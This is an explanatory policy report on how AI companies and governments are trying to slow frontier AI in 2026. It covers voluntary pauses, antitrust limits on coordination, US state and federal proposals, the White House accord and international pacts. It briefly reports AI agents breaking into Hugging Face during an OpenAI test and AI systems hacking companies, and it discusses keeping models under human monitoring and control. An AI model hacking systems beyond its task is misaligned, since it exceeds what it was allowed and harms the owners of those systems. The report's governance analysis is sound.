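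Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models. Safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary period is short by his own standard.

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

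| Date | Step | What it bound its author to |
|---|---|---|
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing, since the signatories were employees |
| August | OpenAI's first pause | A temporary stop, which OpenAI ended itself |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators |
| 12 September | Rivals' replies | OpenAI would match that; Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific |
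| Late September | OpenAI's second pause | A stop until OpenAI was confident of its safeguards |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | At least six weeks' delay, a 14-day wait, and no general release of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's memo | OpenAI would publish its progress on one measure of ability |

Nobody outside the companies can penalise them for breaking these promises. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". He and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control by building it. That is a serious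 commitment, but OpenAI alone would decide when it applied.

### A yardstick for a shared limit

A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next in a passage. If a model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

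Comparing two companies' scores is harder. Suppose a rival predicts the same passage equally well but divides it into half as many pieces. Its perplexity per piece would be 16 instead of 4. Companies can correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to use the same test passage, and none of them could have trained on it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold and still make its model much more capable by training it to reason. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

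OpenAI's criterion for passing the first threshold seems more useful. It would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models improve. But companies would still need to agree on how to test this, and the memo doesn't include a test.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, though release dates are easy to check. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. Google broke no promise, because Hassabis had agreed with Amodei's essay without committing Google to a schedule.

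Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. It does set Anthropic back, but it delays only pretraining, so the company can keep improving its existing models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks of the previous year's. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back more than it would have a year ago, but even with the delay Anthropic is probably advancing faster than it was then.

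### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains his fullest evidence for this. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

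In the two-developer game, a developer that skipped a rule alone would gain less if doing so lost it engineers and customers. Hiring could be a strong incentive, since companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and a rival that becomes "more interested" in a practice may still not adopt it.

His best recent example is Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Altman pledged to match it the same day, and the White House accord later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. But hiring can't explain a reply within a day. Two months of news about AI systems hacking companies probably mattered more.

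The Pentagon dispute is a mixed case. The 38 employees of major AI companies who supported Anthropic in court suggest that many people in the industry admired its position, which may well have helped it recruit. But OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Image generators are a counterexample, because xAI could have copied its rivals' rules against sexual images of real people but changed Grok only after the scandal began.

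Anthropic's promise to pause is a better test of the race to the top than any of these, because the company kept it in place from September 2023 to February 2026. If good practice spread reliably, rivals would have made the same unconditional promise. Anthropic instead weakened its own, arguing that it couldn't act alone, which is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top.

Most of these outcomes seem to depend on how much the practice slows a company down. A company can admit evaluators and still release its next model on time, but copying a six-week delay would push its release back six weeks. Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

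### Why rivals can't simply agree

If a pause works only when everyone joins, the companies could sign an agreement, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The law forbids competitors to agree on prices or jointly limit production, because customers then pay more or get less. A promise to release weaker models or delay releases looks much like a limit on production. Any company may slow down by itself, but it risks legal trouble if it does so in return for a rival's promise.

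Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies defending an agreement to slow down for safety would be making a similar claim.

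Within days of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which they compare to price-fixing, and say that subscribers got less than they paid for. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay, but say it began with the July letter.

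The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The suit was new when *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* described it on 21 September. The class was only proposed, and a judge would have to approve it before four people could represent millions of subscribers.

On the public evidence, the case looks weak. Praising a rival's essay is different from agreeing to do something, and Google's four releases in about five weeks don't look like a joint slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies' conduct caused them a loss. But they may obtain private messages through the courts, and the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. American law lets a successful antitrust plaintiff recover three times the loss.

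### Sharing methods and agreeing on pace

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay. He asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Antitrust officials mostly sided with Altman on the exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. He meant that established companies might use both to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine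 safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

The two agencies addressed a similar question in a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, which Woodward mentioned as a possible model. Companies had worried that warning competitors about hackers might look like collusion. The agencies said that sharing technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. They distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

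Much cooperation on embedded safety rules resembles the exchanges that the agencies approved:

| What AI companies might do together | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new jailbreak or a malicious user | Close to the 2014 statement, so low risk |
| Share a classifier that recognises questions about nerve agents, or run joint tests | Probably lawful if it stays technical |
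| Set a common standard that every model must meet before release | Uncertain, since it affects product design and could exclude small developers |
| Tell each other about unreleased models' abilities or training budgets | Risky, because these are business plans |
| Agree to delay training or release | Highest risk, because it limits output |

Companies can therefore help one another build a rule with much less legal risk than if they promised to wait until everyone has it. That help may be enough for inexpensive rules, which developers might install anyway once they have a working method. A pause is harder to arrange because each company would want proof that its rivals had stopped, including details of training plans and model abilities that rivals should avoid exchanging. A government or an independent auditor could collect this information instead, without showing it to the other companies.

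The Justice Department is considering new guidance on AI safety. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would object, or it can seek an advisory opinion from the FTC. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected opinions from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that if safety could excuse less competition, companies would soon offer many other excuses.

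In guidance, the agencies state what they intend to do, but private customers can still sue companies, as the class action shows, and so can state governments. A court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive in such a suit. An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from those suits too, which is presumably why some of them want one.

The law also affects how companies talk about slowing down. Amodei describes Anthropic's November measures as "voluntary and unilateral", which is legally safe wording. But Anthropic wrote in June that a unilateral pause mostly helps whoever keeps going. Companies can lawfully pause on their own, but the kind of pause Anthropic thinks would work needs a government's help.

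### Sceptics

Some critics, including Ferguson in his remark about moats, think that calls for a slowdown protect the companies that make them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay. He argued that regulating frontier developers, who can afford large legal teams, would let established companies write the rules and then shut others out. He added that Amodei says a lot about how to make AI trustworthy but nothing about how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy.

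Le Pogam's argument is somewhat persuasive against legislation, because rules that apply only to frontier developers spare small companies at first but make it more expensive to become a frontier developer. The argument is much weaker against the voluntary measures, because Anthropic's delay restricts only Anthropic and gives competitors six weeks to catch up.

Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*), "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Fortune noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its stock market listing only a week before calling for a coordinated pause. Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days after the listing, and the shares rose 15.9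 percent that day. If investors reward caution, that supports his argument for a race to the top, but it also means the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than he suggests. One day's trading is poor evidence for either view.

OpenAI's September pause may also have hurt the company less than it seems. Heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing capacity, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training could have freed chips for those customers. Nothing indicates that this was the reason for the pause, and OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

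Another objection is that even sincere pledges are too weak. Only Anthropic's November measures specify lengths of time, and Anthropic can shorten those at any time. The pledges also came from American companies. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, so a joint American pause much longer than that could cost them the whole lead. Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the main obstacle is persuading rivals, especially rival states, to commit to an institution that checks whether they have paused, rather than knowing how to check.

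Amodei partly agrees. He considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and treats Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward compulsory ones. In his second essay, he therefore asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, so that a careful company would no longer have to rely on its rivals' goodwill.

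## American state laws, the White House accord and proposed federal law

Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer do what Anthropic has begun doing alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so Congress has more power over them than any other legislature does. But by early December 2026 it had passed no general law on frontier models. The existing rules come from a few states and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. Almost none of these rules specify what a model must refuse to do. The president can also act against one company at a time.

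### What the states require

California acted first with SB 53, which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act put similar duties on the largest developers, and newer laws in Illinois and California add outside checkers (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The New York dates in the table come from WXXI News and a legal analysis on Mondaq.

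| Law | Whom it covers | From when | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The largest frontier developers | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Much the same, plus registration |
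| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Not yet in force in early December 2026 | Hire independent auditors |
| SB 813 (California) | Organisations that verify AI risks | Not yet operating in early December 2026 | Seek the state's approval and accept its oversight |

SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a rule inside a model, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. If the framework promises a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents, the developer can't quietly turn the classifier off. But each developer chooses what to promise, so two developers with very different rules can both comply. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

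The penalty is also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million. A developer that gained more than $1 million by breaking its framework would still profit after paying California's fine, unless the state counted several violations or customers left.

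Disclosure rules have one advantage over the EU's image ban, because their effects reach other places without anyone's agreement. Once a developer has published a framework for California, people in Texas and France can read it too, and the developer gains little by writing a different one for them. An audit for Illinois probably covers the same model that people use elsewhere.

### Federal attempts to override state law

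Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 a Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, to avoid a patchwork of local rules. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei objected that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave no active oversight. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

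In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order can't repeal them. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. Developers sell the same model in every state, and a state government can't use classified intelligence about weapons to test it. But if Congress removes the state laws and puts little in their place, developers will have fewer duties than they have now.

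Anthropic has been inconsistent about federal preemption of state AI laws. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict. The June framework would also let the government block risky models. It would require independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

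A draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers was much weaker. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also made the standard for blocking a model so strict that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

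Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, doesn't believe the draft was a mistake. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the draft is the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported. Amodei now says he wants states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". As a test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's November essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

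### Executive action in June 2026

The president can restrict a single company without a new statute. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release. According to FN Post's blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the review can last up to 30 days, and the National Security Agency is to develop classified tests of the models' hacking skills. The post also says that a signing ceremony on 21 May was cancelled after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned him about the review. Amodei thought the order too weak and called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

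The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

So the American government can take a frontier model off the market quickly, at least when the developer has not published the weights. Like Indonesia's block on Grok, a suspension stops harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and it adds no safeguard unless the developer agrees to one in the negotiations.

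Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary regulation. A developer that wants to avoid the next suspension has to guess what officials want, which could be stricter refusals, fewer customers or something unrelated to safety. This would be especially hard for Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already declared it a security risk.

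### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now wants the government to call AI in general "super intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

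The accord, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, calls for four layers of checks. Each company needs internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that makes sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

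Most of the White House accord concerns how companies supervise themselves. The exception is a clause under which companies are to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause is the closest thing to a shared embedded safety rule that the American government and the leading developers have all signed, though the accord leaves each company to decide how to enforce it.

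The accord contains no penalties. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, which Anthropic's June framework tried to prevent.

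Some of the signatories had already promised or begun these measures, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to independent evaluators, so the accord probably means less change for them than for the other signatories. The accord also changed the administration's position. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

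On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

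An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company has minimum standards to audit. The deadlines are still useful because nobody can easily judge whether a company's controls are "robust", but outsiders can see whether it has hired an auditor by December 31.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the accord by punishing companies that publicly promise audits and don't carry them out. Cato, a think tank that favours limited government, also expects audits to help courts distinguish reckless companies from unlucky ones after an accident. The accord could therefore matter more than its lack of penalties suggests, since a company that ignored an auditor's warning would struggle to defend itself in court.

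The Commission's power over deceptive promises would not cover a company that never made one. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer refused to sign. It also worries that the accord doesn't limit the government's response, so officials might punish a signatory with export controls, as they did Anthropic in June.

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around 1 February 2027. The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

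### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay contains the most detailed proposal from a company for such a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the principles.

A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Covering internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

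Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would also address the complaint about June's export controls.

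The proposed federal law would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators and to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and would start it at 60 to 90 days. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a competent agency could extend it considerably. The law would also limit how fast AI advances across the whole industry, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

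The power to block a model is the most important part, and its strength would depend on what happens when the testers are late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another framework from June 2026 on this point. That framework requires federal testing before release, but the testers can't block a model, and the developer may release it if the testers miss a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore not stop any releases. If the law instead barred release until the tests were complete, an understaffed agency could hold up every developer, giving them all a reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget.

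The Institute also questions whether private testers are necessary. It thinks the government could do the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier developers.

### A regulator like FINRA

In summer 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

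FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law generally requires firms to be members if they sell securities to the public. A similar AI body could require every American frontier developer to adopt a safeguard, but only if Congress barred non-members from releasing frontier models. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the rules could leave.

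FINRA also enforces federal securities laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues that self-regulation can supplement government regulation but not replace it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the Commission behind it. The American nuclear operators' inspection scheme, which also has a government regulator behind it, supports Steele's view.

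### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff and argues that slowing down is not enough.

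The table compares the proposals with the measures already in place:

| Measure | Who decides | Who is covered | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer writes the framework; the state enforces it | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Each company, its auditor and its board | Six signatories | No legal penalty in the text |
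| Export controls, as in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Any company it chooses to restrict | Suspended access to the model |
| Amodei's principles | Federal agencies and testers they license | All frontier companies | The government can block training, internal use or release |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The industry, under a federal agency | Every frontier developer, if Congress makes membership compulsory | Fines or expulsion, if it follows FINRA |
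| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Anyone developing superintelligence, and all advanced developers during the pause | The work itself would be illegal |

Only the measures in the last three rows could impose rules on a developer that had promised nothing and that no official had singled out, without letting it write those rules itself. All of them need an act of Congress.

### Regulatory capture and small models

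In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Terry (2026) makes a similar but milder point in the conservative National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writing that Amodei is asking the government to apply his own proposed rules to all his competitors.

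Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even though people accused it of seeking regulatory capture. His principles would restrict Anthropic as well, and the power to block internal training could hurt a leading company more than a start-up. But the leaked draft is awkward for this defence because it resembles what a company seeking capture would ask Congress for, which is weak federal rules that replace stronger state ones.

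The worry about start-ups also applies to makers of small custom models, who couldn't afford auditors and lawyers. SB 53's thresholds largely address it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. Even above that threshold, the law's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

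But that is also about the most common size among models with their safeguards removed, so the thresholds that protect small developers also exclude those models from the laws. Lowering the thresholds would burden thousands of harmless projects and do little about people who publish modified models anonymously. The present thresholds therefore seem about right, as long as nobody expects the laws to produce a universal rule.

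### Trump's opposition and the call for a ban

Trump has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", argues that AI brings enormous economic growth, and prefers that companies police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Others who oppose regulation fear that slowing American companies would let China catch up.

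On China, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with stricter chip export controls, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This might work for a delay of a few months, but it depends on the government enforcing all of it well.

Amodei himself acknowledges that self-policing leaves the public at risk if even one company defects. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center adds that AI developers' decisions harm the public, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce that harm. Both points match the incentives in the two-developer game.

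Supporters of a ban think that Amodei's rules would also fail. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that Amodei's proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Ignoring training time, a 60-day wait allows up to six generations of models a year and a 90-day wait allows four. Slowing progress would therefore depend mostly on Amodei's limit on the speed of the whole industry, which is the least specific of his principles.

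Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a government that approves models one by one would give dangerous companies "a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but a ban has a related problem, because someone has to decide when a system surpasses human abilities. A complete pause avoids that problem by stopping everything above some amount of compute, which is much easier to measure, but it also stops safe projects.

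Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A federal ban would spare American companies from having to trust one another, but it would not stop developers abroad.

### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI regulation will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republicans to vote against the president.

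Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. They also have an electoral reason to cooperate, because more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Trump has also signed an accord that mentions future laws, which makes it a little harder for him to reject every bill.

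A bill that Trump would sign might well require the accord's audits and, in return, override state laws. That could put every American frontier developer under the same audit requirement for the first time, including companies that never signed the accord. But it could also end the state laws that already require developers to follow their published frameworks and report accidents.

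## An international agreement and how it could be checked

Even the strictest American law would leave developers in other countries free to build what they like, so a universal rule would need an agreement between governments. The nearest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and asked other countries to support that principle.

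### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

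| Guardrail | Who would have to act | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers and deployers | Whether someone can stop a system today, but not whether it will always obey |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Developers | The reports, but not the incidents a developer leaves out |
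| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Developers, and governments that supply experts | Whether the experts got in |
| The public can trust that AI does good and stays away from bad actors | Everyone | Very little |

Only the first guardrail concerns how a system behaves, so only it could become an embedded safety rule. But its term "control" could mean an emergency stop, a person who approves every important action, or a model trained never to resist correction, and developers would have to build each differently. The wording also doesn't specify whose wishes count, and Chinese and American officials already mean different things by safe AI.

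At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global AI compact with human oversight and "safety by design", according to The Telegraph (India)'s *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. A year later, governments were still discussing whether to have one.

Burnham relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a warning from AISI's two directors. They believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They see no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

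Even if every government signed the compact and every developer meant to comply, developers might still not know how to build in the rule Burnham wants.

Time is another problem. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less. If it kept doubling every five months, those tasks would be about five times as long by the Manchester summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

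The AI Security Institute (AISI) has promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out its thinking so far. The paper describes the practices developers most urgently need and says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements". In July, a network of national AI institutes finished its first guidance on how to evaluate AI. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

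The Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reports that King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which the Ditchley Foundation published, on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

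Australia may offer a more practical model. Its government announced in November that it would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet these requirements through the network of institutes. If enough countries accepted one another's tests, a developer could satisfy many governments with one set of safeguards, without a treaty. But Australia hasn't yet passed the law, and a developer that sold nothing there could ignore it.

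### What earlier agreements require

Governments and companies have made AI pledges at international meetings since 2023, and the table shows how little the main ones require.

| Date | Agreement | Who joined | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Cooperating on AI risks, with no specific duty |
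| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Setting their own risk thresholds and publishing safety frameworks |
| November 2024 | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The United States and China | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, with no checks |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Shared aims, such as open and inclusive AI |
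| August 2025 | UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to every UN member | Discussion, and an annual report that may not prescribe policy |
| September 2026 | Call for international safety measures | 22 countries, according to the Russian technology site iXBT | Supporting checks before launch and sharing information on incidents |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Talks, and a channel for warnings |

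The Seoul commitments are the most specific. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if its safeguards couldn't keep the risks below that point. The signatories included the main American developers and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

On paper, the Seoul commitments are a shared rule about when to stop, but each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. *Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. No institution had the job of deciding whether the accusation was right. In February 2026, Anthropic made its own promise to pause conditional, and it did not need to ask any of the governments that had welcomed the commitments.

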